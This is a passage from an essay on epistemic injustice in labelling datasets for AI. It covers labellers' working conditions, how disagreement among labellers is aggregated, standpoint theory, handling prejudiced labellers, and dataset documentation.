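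Most of these workers had nowhere to report a bad question. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise say in *Discipline and Label* that labellers seldom get to challenge the labels they apply, even when the categories come from a society very different from their own. One client labelling street scenes had to revise its instructions to cover people lying on benches or on the ground. A labeller who regularly saw people sleeping outside could have pointed out the gap on the first day. Adding a comment box is not hard, and one of the platforms already had one for some tasks.

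### Pay, fear and silence

People who can't afford to lose a job are less likely to argue with a client, so low pay can contribute to epistemic injustice even though it is not one in itself. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 81 data workers, conducted with the African Content Moderators Union, whose leaders helped write the questions. Of the 58 who answered the question about pay, 42 earned 500 dollars a month or less, compared with average earnings in Kenya of 590 dollars. Nearly a quarter of those who gave their contract length had contracts of under three months. Of the 63 who answered the question about problems at work, 52 reported fear of reprisal for speaking up and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements.

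These figures may not be typical of the industry, because the union sent the survey to its own network, 67 of the 81 respondents were unemployed at the time, and all but three had worked as content moderators. But there is similar evidence from elsewhere. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the research project Fairwork that only 4 of 16 online work platforms paid at least the local minimum wage. In the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) describes the work as essential but mostly precarious. In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* reported an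 accusation that the data company Scale AI had spied on AI trainers.

Workers have started to organise. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which is fighting underpayment in work that ranges from moderation to sex chatbots. In December, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) described Data Workers United, a new initiative that aims to connect such efforts across countries. Staff at the Argentine company that Miceli and Posada visited had already won fixed salaries and benefits by organising. A secure contract may do more for honest labelling than a comment box, because it lets workers use the box without risking their income.

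### Crowdworkers, experts and lived experience

Dataset builders can hire crowdworkers, who take short tasks online from clients they never meet, or domain experts, who have studied or worked on the subject. They can also look for people with lived experience, such as those who have received the kind of abuse being labelled. These groups overlap, since a crowdworker may well have received such abuse.

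In 2019 Desmond Patton and colleagues compared how Chicago-based domain experts and graduate students labelled tweets for a project on aggression and loss among gang-involved young people. The two groups disagreed enough for the researchers to argue that such tweets need readers with expertise in the setting. Such a comparison shows where local knowledge changes how a tweet is read, but deciding who read a particular tweet correctly would take other evidence, such as an explanation from the person who wrote it.

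Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, asked 57 people to judge YouTube comments about six celebrities whom many users wanted to "cancel", or shut out of public life. The labellers were 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. On a scale from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable), the groups' average ratings were almost the same, at 2.09 for activists, 2.04 for researchers and 2.02 for students. The groups differed more on particular celebrities. For example, students thought that 18 per cent of the comments about J.K. Rowling attacked her, while activists thought 12 per cent did.

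Each person labelled about a tenth of the comments, so a typical comment was labelled by three students, one or two activists and one researcher. This is enough to compare the groups over hundreds of comments, but not to say what activists think of any one comment. The study also provides little evidence about lived experience, since activists who campaign against abuse have not necessarily been its targets. Nearly all the labellers were white, most were Italian, and, as Lo and colleagues acknowledge, they knew cancelling more as spectators than as participants.

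Better evidence of what lived experience adds comes from Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse. Chandhiramowuli worked with Tattle for eight months in 2024 and reported on it with colleagues. Tattle's contributors included journalists, social workers and psychologists who had faced such abuse or worked closely with people who had. While adding to a list of more than 650 slurs, they pointed out that some sexual slurs against women also demean sex work as a profession, and suggested "profession" as a new category. On a second project, a set of Hindi prompts for testing chatbots, they argued for replacing the topic "sex-related crimes" with "sexual violence".

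A crowdworker choosing from fixed options couldn't have made either suggestion, however much she knew. So some of the apparent difference between experts and crowdworkers may come from what dataset builders let each group say. The Tattle study had no crowdworkers for comparison. Its contributors were mostly professionals, so Táíwò's worry about elites applies here too.

Lived experience gives people expertise about particular things. Someone who has faced insults about her caste is likely to recognise a veiled one, but she may not know how common it is or how people in another region would take it. A dataset builder can match the labeller to the question, asking a pharmacist whether a dose is dangerous and wheelchair users whether a compliment is demeaning.

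### What it costs to explain

People with the relevant experience may have to read insults that others have used against them, and then explain to strangers why they hurt. Berenstain's term "epistemic exploitation" applies if they do this under pressure and without pay. Tattle tried to limit the harm by opening the documents only during workshops, which lasted no more than 90 minutes and took place at most once a week. For the Hindi project, it also offered counselling. Contributors worked in groups, and those who didn't want to type could talk while others wrote.

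The Hindi project paid 1,200 rupees, or about 13.50 dollars, an hour, roughly ten times the Indian industry rate. Tattle later shared out unspent money at 932 rupees per workshop, raising the rate to:

(1,800 + 932) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1,820 rupees an hour

Most of the contributors interviewed were satisfied with the pay, but a technology policy consultant had turned the project down because she expected more. Her reaction is understandable, since ten times a very low wage may still be less than a consultant usually earns. Tattle also learned that its bid had looked expensive and that funders were unlikely to pay for larger datasets made this way. Yet even if all 23 contributors had attended all six workshops, their fees would have totalled about $4,200 for a planned 2,000 prompts, or $2.10 per prompt, excluding staff time and counselling.

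Projects can also offer labellers authorship. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues did so to recognise their labellers' intellectual contribution, and in languages with fewer than 100 documents they extended the offer to people who had labelled everything available. Most of the labellers belonged to the research community, where authorship helps a career. Authorship is less useful to someone who needs money for rent, and publishing the name of someone who helped compile a list of slurs could expose them to abuse. Contributors should be able to choose between their own name, a pseudonym and no credit, and should be paid whichever they choose.

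Labellers should be paid even when the project serves a good cause. Lo and colleagues' labellers were unpaid volunteers, although the team asked them about the emotional effects of the work. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers about the labour costs of AI without paying them for answering its ten questions. A short survey is a small request, but people in well-studied groups get many such requests. The cause may also matter more to the builder than to the contributors. Some of the journalists Tattle worked with had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was even a problem worth solving.

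### Can a model stand in for a labeller?

Using a language model to label vile comments can spare people from reading thousands of them. Some researchers have tried to make models answer as members of particular groups. Mohammadi and colleagues gave four models identities defined by gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and asked them whether tweets were sexist. On the Spanish tweets, adding the identities lowered accuracy from 64 to 58 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 81 to 80 for GPT-4o mini, but raised it from 75 to 77 for GPT-4o. With only 366 tweets, changes of one or two points mean very little.

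Mohammadi and colleagues merged each model's six answers to a tweet into a majority verdict, as they did with the human labels. If a model simulating a Black woman had correctly reproduced a view that most labellers rejected, that answer would have been outvoted or counted as a mistake. The result is therefore evidence that simulated identities don't help models match the majority, but it shows little about whether models can represent a minority.

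Lo and colleagues tested six small models without giving them identities. Two, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, agreed least with the activists for five of the six celebrities. Noise alone doesn't explain this result. The activists' combined labels were noisy because so few activists labelled each comment, but the researchers' labels, with about one person per comment, were probably noisier. In 2026 Wang and colleagues had more success with profiles, though only in estimating averages. The models in the two 2025 studies are old, and newer ones may well imitate people better.

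If a future model could predict exactly what label each member of a group would choose, its predictions would be as useful as the labels for training a filter, but they would not be the group's testimony. A person can object to the question or complain later about how the builder used her answer. She can also change her mind after talking to others, as Carmita Wood did. A model trained to imitate women like her from what they had already written would probably also have given "personal reasons" for her resignation.

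A model might also generate a good new concept, but the women concerned would still have to say whether it described what had happened to them. Builders can use models to find comments that people are likely to dispute, and send those to human labellers. Builders should record any label a model produces as the model's estimate, never as the view of the group it was imitating.

### An instruction that labellers can contest

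Here is a hypothetical instruction for the company that wants to hide abusive comments on its forum, with a version that gives labellers more room to disagree:

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Mark a comment abusive if it contains a slur, an insult or a threat. | We want to hide comments that attack or frighten people. Does this one, as you understand it? |
| Choose "abusive" or "not abusive". | Choose "abusive", "not abusive", "I can't tell" or "the question doesn't fit". You may add a reason in any language. |
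| Example: any comment with a slur is abusive. | Here is the same slur used by an attacker and by a friend, and a third case on which our labellers disagreed, with their reasons. |
| Answers that differ from ours are low quality, and we will not pay for them. | We pay by the hour. If you think one of our answers is wrong, press "contest". This will not affect your pay or your access to work. |
| Do not discuss this task. | You may discuss these instructions with other labellers, skip any comment, or stop for the day. |

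Suppose one wheelchair basketball player writes to another, "Still the slowest crip on the court. See you Sunday." The builder has listed this as abusive. A labeller who uses a wheelchair chooses "not abusive" and presses "contest". She explains that players tease each other like this and that the second sentence is an invitation. Under the original instruction, she would have lost her pay for the item. Under the new one, the builder handles her objection as follows:

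1. Remove the comment from every labeller's score until somebody has reviewed it.
2. Give the comment, the surrounding conversation and her reason to a paid reviewer who knows the community and didn't write the original answer.
3. Send her the decision and the reasons for it within a week.
4. If the reviewer agrees with her, correct the answer, restore the score of anyone who lost points over it, and add the case to the instructions.
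5. If the reviewer disagrees, keep her label and her reason in the data anyway.

Reviewing the judgements that labellers contest adds to the cost of a dataset. Suppose five people label each of 10,000 comments, at 20 seconds a judgement and $15 an hour. The labelling costs about $4,170. If labellers contest 2 per cent of the 50,000 judgements and each review takes three minutes at the same rate, the reviews add $750, or 18 per cent. Reviewing all the contested judgements about a comment together would reduce this cost.

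Labellers who have seen other clients ban people for asking questions may not press the button to contest an answer, so the builder shouldn't take their silence for agreement. One way to check is to include five answers that the builder knows are wrong, leave them out of everyone's score, and see whether anybody contests them.

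## Disagreement among labellers and whose judgment should count

Careful labellers will still disagree after everyone has had a fair hearing, and the dataset builder has to decide what to record. Suppose a fifth of a population belongs to a group of whom 80 per cent would call a certain text offensive. Of everyone else, only 30 per cent would. In a large panel that matches the population, the share calling the text offensive is:

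(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 40 per cent

The majority label is therefore "not offensive". If the builder recruits equal numbers from the two groups instead, the share is:

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 55 per cent

The label is now "offensive", although nobody has changed their mind, because the result changes once the group fills more than 40 per cent of the panel. Proportional representation gave the group its share of the seats but did not ensure that the label reflected what its members knew about the text. Equal numbers produced the label most of its members would have chosen, but only because the builder happened to pick a quota above that threshold. In both cases, the choice of quota determined the label before anybody asked why the two groups disagreed.

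With a small panel, the majority label also depends on which labellers happen to be chosen. If five labellers are drawn at random from the matching panel, there is a 32 per cent chance that at least three of them will call the text offensive. If they are drawn from the equal panel, the chance is 59 per cent.

### Votes and reliability scores

Majority voting works well when any competent person can find the answer, such as whether a word is a noun. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, note that one labeller may be enough for such a task. Choosing a rule for breaking ties also takes judgement. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in African languages, had four labellers for some posts. When the labellers split evenly in Amharic, Somali, Yoruba and two other languages, the builders gave priority to "hate". That is reasonable if missing hate speech is the worse mistake,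 but someone who sees only the final label can't tell that the vote was tied.

Other methods estimate how reliable each labeller is. Most of them descend from a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which works roughly like this:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeller's error rates by comparing her labels with those guesses.
3. Guess the true labels again, giving more weight to labellers with fewer errors.
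4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers, give the general form. The probability that an item's true label is z is proportional to:

p(z) × p(y₁ | z, a₁) × p(y₂ | z, a₂) × …

Here y₁ is the first labeller's label and a₁ stands for her estimated error rates. The formula assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats all disagreement as error.

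Like a faulty check question, this can penalise people for knowing more. Suppose every labeller is careful and records what she believes 95 per cent of the time. On a fifth of the comments, members of a small community recognise a friendly insult that everyone else takes for abuse. If the model has settled on the majority's answers, it estimates an outsider's accuracy at 95 per cent and a member's at:

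(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 77 per cent

When two labels are equally likely, a vote's weight is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the labeller's estimated accuracy. An outsider's vote weighs 2.94 and a member's 1.21. If two members call a comment friendly and one outsider calls it abusive, a simple majority vote gives "friendly", but the weighted vote gives "abusive", by 2.94 to 2.42. The members' votes weigh less only because they understood the jokes, which is very like Fricker's credibility deficit.

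Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) point out that researchers commonly call any departure from the inferred truth "spam", whether or not the labeller was trying. Their model, NUTMEG, lets each group have its own correct answer to each item. In the model, a labeller who is paying attention gives her group's answer, and one who isn't answers according to her own habits. The model estimates how often each labeller pays attention.

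The test of NUTMEG used 150 simulated labellers, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and four older reliability models became less accurate about the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of labellers' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used reliability model. But this was an easy test, because the simulation gave everyone in a group the same underlying opinion, as NUTMEG assumes.

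Small groups also needed many more labels. When a group made up 30 per cent of the labellers, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion 92 per cent of the time. When a group made up 10 per cent, even 15 were not enough. Much of this is probably because, as in a pool that matches the census, some items (about 17 per cent in the first case and 21 per cent in the second) had no labeller from the group. Sending each item to a few members of the group would take far fewer labels than adding labellers at random.

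On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings of politeness better than models trained on majority labels or on all the individual labels. The models did not differ significantly in predicting ratings of offensiveness. In both tests, Ivey and colleagues left out groups that supplied 5 per cent or less of the labels, so we don't know whether the method helps the smallest groups.

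### Keeping the disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve labellers' differing judgements. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, which collects several labels but eventually merges them into a group opinion, from a strong form, which keeps them separate throughout. Both forms start from disaggregated labels, which are recorded person by person.

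A builder can summarise these as a soft label, the share of labellers who chose each option. For the text in the panel example, the soft label is 40 per cent "offensive". This reflects the panel's judgments more accurately than a plain "not offensive", but it still depends on the quota. A panel with equal numbers from each group would give 55 per cent. The figures for the separate groups, 80 and 30 per cent, stay the same whichever quota the builder uses.

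Models can also predict what each labeller would say. Usually, the model turns a text into a list of numbers, the same for every labeller, and combines it with what it has learned about one person to predict her label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition to test such models. One task was to predict which of 506 people would find Twitter and Reddit replies in nine languages ironic. The best system got 28.9 per cent of the individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than this baseline.

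The results were much better for two small datasets in which the same four people had labelled nearly everything and explained their answers. In one, where the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another, the best error rate was 12.4 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for the simple guess. The explanations helped, though an explanation can also give away the label. Every labeller in the tests had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people.

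These models work least well for the people who most need them. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each standard deviation by which a labeller disagreed with others more than average, the squared error of the predictions rose by 2.5 per cent of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase is:

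0.025 × (5 − 1)² = 0.4

For comparison, a model that is always wrong by one point has a squared error of 1. The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference, so asking dissenters for more labels may not help.

Some of these dissenters may have been careless, since someone who clicks at random also disagrees with others and is hard to predict. The study can't distinguish careless labellers from those who consistently hold an unpopular view. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that builders who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. That makes sense if labellers disagree because the instructions are vague, but if they disagree because they know different things, such guidelines would improve predictions by removing the knowledge the dataset was supposed to keep.

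Belay and colleagues try a compromise that avoids training a separate model for each labeller. They measure how often each pair of labellers agrees on texts both have labelled, group those who tend to agree into clusters, and train models to predict each cluster's answer. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, they sorted eleven labellers into three clusters. Demographic traits explain little of the variation between individuals' labels, so grouping people by how they label may well work better than grouping them by those traits, and it doesn't require asking them about their identity.

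Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, Belay and colleagues report that grouping labellers into clusters led to better text classification than either majority voting or training a separate model for each labeller. But they scored the results against majority labels, so correctly predicting a dissenting cluster's answer could not raise a model's score unless it also helped the model predict the majority label.

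*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) warns that perspectivism, which keeps every labeller's judgement, favours research teams with the money to hire many labellers. It also warns that detailed information about those labellers puts their privacy at risk.

### Juries chosen by the user

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person using a classifier decide whose judgements it should follow. Their system works in four steps:

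1. A model learns to predict how each labeller in a dataset would rate a comment.
2. The user fills the seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men, split evenly between four racial groups.
3. The software repeatedly draws labellers who fit those seats and predicts their ratings.
4. It combines the predictions into a verdict and shows how the jurors divided.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white people on their juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of labellers, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier trained on merged labels. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably make smaller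 errors.

The jury makes an otherwise hidden choice visible. In the panel example, a user who wants the verdict "offensive" only has to give the group more than 40 per cent of the seats. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on users being well-intentioned. Unlike a real jury, which can ask for more evidence, these jurors never meet or read the comment, so a labeller who rated a few dozen posts years ago may be "voting" on thousands she has never seen.

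Xu and Jurgens find that most studies of fairness in this area report gaps between groups without saying which outcome would be fair. They recommend judging the methods by epistemic justice, which requires some account of who knows about what.

### What standpoint theory claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* defines situated knowledge as "knowledge that reflects the particular perspectives of the knower". Donna Haraway made the term famous in 1988. She attacked the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere, which she called the "god trick". She also rejected the idea that all views are equally good, and warned against romanticising the views of the oppressed.

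Standpoint theory goes further and holds that some social positions give an epistemic advantage. It began with the Marxist idea that workers could understand capitalism in ways capitalists could not. Feminists including Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins extended this to other kinds of subordination. Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people. Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in white households and, as "outsiders within", saw things the families preferred not to notice about themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* cautiously states the main claim, that such positions "can become sites of epistemic privilege".

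Alison Wylie's version of standpoint theory is the most useful for a dataset builder. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), she says that a viable standpoint theory can't assume that all members of a group share an essential nature, or that marginalised people automatically know better. She distinguishes a social location, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about how their position shapes what they and others know. Which positions help depends on what someone is trying to find out, and for some purposes a detached observer may do better.

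Social location also covers more than the categories on a demographic form. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, gives the example of people who work overnight. They know things about a city that day workers don't, whatever their race or gender. A panel balanced on race and gender could easily include no night workers.

Liam Kofi Bright wants to drop the requirement that people achieve a standpoint. He worries that the requirement lets an educated elite decide in advance what the marginalised think. Achieving a standpoint would then mean coming "to agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". For him, a group's standpoint is the view that would win a vote among its affected members. Milanovich replies that deferring to what most members believe can leave out the critical work, because social structures have shaped those beliefs.

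The disagreement applies directly to labels. Taking a majority label for each group resembles Bright's vote, but only among the people who happened to be in the pool. On the classical view, that label records a social location at best. Carmita Wood's colleagues would have given much less useful answers on a rating form before they met and talked than afterwards. A dataset builder who wants judgments formed through such discussion has to pay people to meet and talk about the texts.

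Bright's worry is still a good reason not to let the builder decide which labellers count as critically aware, since he may well choose those who agree with him. The builder can also use votes and discussions to check each other. If a workshop proposes a new category, for example, he can test whether other community members recognise it.

### Four questions in one label

Wylie's point that an advantage depends on the task suggests splitting questions such as "Is this offensive?" into narrower ones. Suppose someone on an Indian student forum writes about a classmate, "He obviously got in on the quota." Indian universities reserve places for castes that have long faced discrimination. A labeller asked whether the comment is offensive could be answering any of four questions.

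Whether the classmate holds a reserved place is a factual question that the admissions record settles. Someone who has seen the record deserves to be believed until better evidence turns up. His caste gives him no special authority on this point, because social position can make people more likely to notice a fact but can't make their claims true.

A labeller in Ohio may see the remark only as a comment about admissions, while students from the castes concerned have heard it many times and know what usually follows. Members of the community should have most of the authority over what the remark means among these students, because the meaning depends on how they use the words. People who make such remarks belong to the community too, but they have a reason not to notice the insult. The builder can also look at how the classmate and others replied.

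The classmate has close to the final word on whether the remark hurt him. Nobody can overrule him by pointing out that most people wouldn't mind. He has less authority on how common such remarks are, or on how another student would feel.

Whether the forum should hide the comment is a question of policy, and someone who correctly recognises an insult may still be wrong about what to do with it. Some students may want the comment to stay up so that others can answer it. This decision belongs to the people who will live under the rule, acting through whoever has the authority to make it. The people targeted by the remarks need enough power in the process that the rest can't simply outvote them.

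Some disagreements disappear when the builder asks these questions separately. In the panel example, most of the minority might have been answering "Would this hurt people like me?" while most of the others were answering "Should somebody remove it?" The two groups might agree if each were asked both questions.

### Relativism and mistakes

Critics object that if every label expresses a perspective, no label can be wrong. NUTMEG is open to this objection because it allows a separate truth for each group. Separate answers make sense for what a phrase means in each community, but not for whether a dose of medicine is dangerous.

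Standpoint theorists can't be complete relativists, because nobody could have an advantage if all views were equally good. Wylie proposes judging claims by familiar standards, such as how well they fit the evidence, whether they are consistent and how much they explain. These standards can conflict, and which matters most depends on the project. In *Feminist Philosophy of Science: Standpoint Matters*, Wylie argues that the difference social experience makes is contingent and depends on the problem or domain. A dataset builder can therefore check whether a community's labels are better for a particular purpose. For example, if its members are right that an insult is friendly, we would expect most recipients to have replied in kind rather than reported it.

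A more practical worry is that builders will preserve mistakes and call them perspectives. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and others, who found that labellers gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four tasks. If the answers are yes or no and the slips are independent, a 15 per cent chance of a slip each time is enough to explain the figure:

2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 25 per cent

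Slips like these make any single label doubtful, but they can't explain a large gap between two big groups that are equally careful, because they make the gap look smaller. If 15 per cent of labels are slips, the gap in the labels is only 70 per cent of the gap in people's real opinions, so the 50-point gap in the panel example would reflect a real gap of about 71 points.

Asking labellers for their reasons helps to separate mistakes from real differences. In the dataset VariErr, which Leonardelli and colleagues used in their competition, four people labelled 500 items and explained each label. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 pairs of label and explanation, including their own, was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the labeller later rejects her own reason for it. If she stands by her reason and the others still disagree, the dataset's builder has good grounds for keeping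 both labels.

This method favours people who explain themselves easily, so a weak explanation is a good reason to ask a follow-up question but not to delete the label.

### Prejudiced labellers

A 2022 study by Sap and others, which Maurer and colleagues summarise, found that more conservative labellers rated anti-Black statements as less toxic, and posts in African American English as more toxic, than other labellers did. If a dataset builder has to respect every perspective, these ratings seem to deserve respect too.

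A dataset builder can keep a label but give it more weight on some questions than on others. Ratings like these are good evidence of how some readers react, which is useful to a researcher studying prejudice. They are poor evidence of what a phrase in African American English means, unless the labeller speaks it, and no evidence of whether an anti-Black statement hurt the person it was aimed at. Standpoint theory does not support the idea that a view has authority just because someone holds it.

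Soft labels do not correct for labellers' prejudice. If a third of the labellers mark a harmless post as toxic because of its dialect, the soft label gives the post a one-third chance of being toxic.

Removing conservatives from the pool would be a mistake. The finding concerns averages, so excluding them all would repeat the ecological fallacy. It would also remove people who may know, for instance, how members of a strict church tease each other. The builder can instead test each labeller for the prejudice. People who speak both African American English and standard English could write 50 pairs of messages, with each pair saying the same thing in the two dialects. A labeller who regularly rates the African American English version as more toxic is reacting to the dialect, and the builder can give her ratings of posts in that dialect less weight when estimating what the posts mean.

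The builder should choose this test and its threshold before looking at anyone's labels. Otherwise the builder would be tempted to find prejudice only in people whose answers are inconvenient. On questions of policy, a prejudiced member of the forum still has an equal vote, but others can limit what the vote may decide, for example by ruling out any policy that allows threats.

### Disagreement inside a group

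In the panel example, one in five members of the minority did not find the text offensive. A single label for the group would erase their judgment, just as the population's majority vote erased the group's. They may be the group's least informed members, or they may belong to a smaller group within it. For example, some older gay men still hear "queer" as the word people shouted at them, while many younger people use it to describe themselves, and neither side is mistaken about what the word means to them.

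The dataset's builder can record that 80 per cent of the group objected to the comment, along with the reasons on both sides, without deciding what the software should do with it. A defender of group labels could fairly answer that the software eventually has to do something, and that 80 per cent is a clear majority. But whoever sets the policy can make that decision, and can use the recorded reasons to look for a rule that suits more people. The forum could, for example, leave "queer" alone when people use it about themselves and hide it when the person it is aimed at complains.

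If members disagree about what their community as a whole should accept, the dataset builder shouldn't treat one faction as speaking for everyone. Táíwò's criticism of deferring to whoever is in the room applies here too. Members outside that faction have a better chance of being heard if people label each text alone before discussing it.

### Choosing a method

The builder should decide which question the labels have to answer, and only then how to combine them:

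| Question | Method | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Majority vote or a reliability model, with outside evidence for disputed items | The outvoted labellers keep turning out to be right |
| Meaning in a community | Labels from several members, kept separately with their reasons | Members recognise a use of the words that the labels don't record |
| Harm experienced | Separate labels from people the text could target, reported as a share of that group | People keep reporting comments that the dataset calls harmless |
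| Policy | A rule or jury chosen openly by those with the decision right, before they see its verdicts | Someone changes the jury after seeing a verdict they dislike |

A dataset used to answer more than one of these questions needs more than one column of labels. Builders can merge the columns later for software that accepts only a single label, as long as they keep the originals.

If one group of labellers has a low average reliability score, the builder should look at where the group's members lost points. Errors spread evenly over all kinds of comment suggest carelessness or confusing instructions, while errors concentrated on one kind, such as jokes in a particular dialect, suggest that the group knows something the other labellers don't.

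The builder can also reweight each group's labels to see what every majority label would be if the panel had a different mix of people. Suppose that moving from proportional to equal weights changes 600 of 10,000 labels. The builder should take those 600 back to people who know the communities involved and ask them which of the four questions the labellers were answering.

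## Documenting the dataset and checking the result

Someone who downloads the dataset can't tell that 600 of its labels depend on the mix of labellers unless the builder has written this down. Good documentation lets later users see whose knowledge the data reflects and who made the decisions, so they can judge how far to trust a label and know whom to ask about it. It comes too late to give anyone a say in those decisions, but it makes it harder to present one client's definition of hate speech as what people in general find hateful.

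### What the standard forms ask

Builders can choose from several standard forms. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of datasheets from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its properties. In 2022 Mark Díaz and colleagues introduced CrowdWorkSheets, which focus on labelling.

| Form | Typical questions | What a later user learns |
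|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Why these texts? Which variety of the language? Who spoke or wrote, who labelled, and in what situation? | Whether the speakers and labellers resemble the people the software is for |
| Datasheet | Who created the dataset, who paid, and for what purpose? Did people consent, and can they withdraw? Who maintains it? | Who is responsible, and where to send a correction |
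| CrowdWorkSheet | Which parts of the task are subjective? Whose perspectives did the builder seek? What did labellers earn? How did their answers become the final labels? | How far the final label reflects what individual labellers said |

Suppose a dataset labels a joke between wheelchair basketball players as abusive. The data statement might show that no labeller used a wheelchair, and the CrowdWorkSheet might show that the builder merged five answers by majority vote. Readers could use the datasheet to find where to report the mistake.

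But all three forms describe the finished dataset. None has a standard question about requests the builder refused, categories that people proposed without success, or objections the builder overruled. CrowdWorkSheets come closest, with a question about how communication with labellers influenced the work, but a builder can answer it truthfully without mentioning anyone who complained. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, suggests asking of any AI system who decided what matters and which alternatives they overlooked. Nobody has tested whether such questions help, but they would be easy to add.

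The builder could keep a log of disputes over labels. If forum members ask for an "affectionate insult" label and a manager refuses because there are too few examples, the builder should record who asked, who refused and why, and include the members' reply in their own words. A researcher studying reclaimed insults who read that entry would know not to rely on the "abusive" labels. At ten minutes an entry, sixty entries would take ten hours.

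A log can also expose people. In a village of 200, an entry such as "two women refused to be recorded" may identify both of them. The builder can limit what it publishes to the number of refusals and the general reasons, and should ask those who refused before publishing even that. People who objected should also check the summary of their objection, since the builder has an interest in making it sound unreasonable.

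### Reading the gaps in speech data

*Mind the data gap(s)* (Markl, 2022) offers a reflective exercise for recognising gaps in speech and language datasets, and the power relations they reveal, before anyone compiles or uses the data. The exercise combines work on dataset documentation and sociolinguistics with Data Feminism and Design Justice, two approaches to examining who holds power over data and design. It is useful to dataset builders because it prompts them to explain a gap as well as report it as a percentage.

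Speech datasets have many gaps. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) reviewed a sample of them and found that only 3 per cent included non-binary speakers. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audited six datasets and found that between 0 and 1.4 per cent of speakers were measurably queer. At 1.4 per cent, a dataset of 1,000 speakers would include 14 such speakers, too few to test reliably whether software works worse for them. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias in speech software, reports that standard datasets favour fluent speech and contain very little from people who stammer or have Parkinson's disease.

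These percentages don't show why people are missing. The form may have had no box for them, they may be in the dataset but have preferred not to say, the recruiters may never have reached them, or they may have refused to take part. Adding a box fixes only the first problem. If people refused, justice may require leaving the gap, and a builder who fills it with recordings bought elsewhere overrides their refusal. Sheppard and colleagues also examined two datasets that queer people had helped to create for their own community, so recruitment on other terms is at least possible.

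Totals and averages for a large collection can obscure gaps in particular languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) defines a gap as a mismatch between the claims made about a whole collection and the evidence for a particular language. For example, a builder may report how well labellers agreed across the whole collection but not in each language. If 19 languages have an average agreement score of 0.82 and the twentieth scores 0.42, the overall average is still 0.80. Another builder may relabel the same texts several times and count each version as a new dataset.

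### Measuring a credibility deficit

Some researchers want to measure epistemic injustice directly. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, start from the gap between an ideal condition, I\*, and the actual one, I:

deficit = |I\* − I|

For testimonial injustice, the measure compares the speaker's reliability, which is the ideal value, with the credibility she actually receives. For testimonial quieting, it compares the uptake her contribution should have had with the uptake it got. Quaresmini and colleagues count a deficit as an injustice only if it is systematic and comes from prejudice about identity.

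Take the labellers who recognised friendly insults that outsiders mistook for abuse. They were right 95 per cent of the time, but the reliability model estimated their accuracy at 77 per cent:

|0.95 − 0.77| = 0.18

The outsiders, by contrast, received too much credibility. The model credited them with 95 per cent accuracy, but they misread the jokes and were right only 77 per cent of the time. Their result is also 0.18. The formula is meant for shortfalls, and Quaresmini and colleagues leave excess credibility to future work. A builder who uses it should therefore record whether each gap is a shortfall or an excess.

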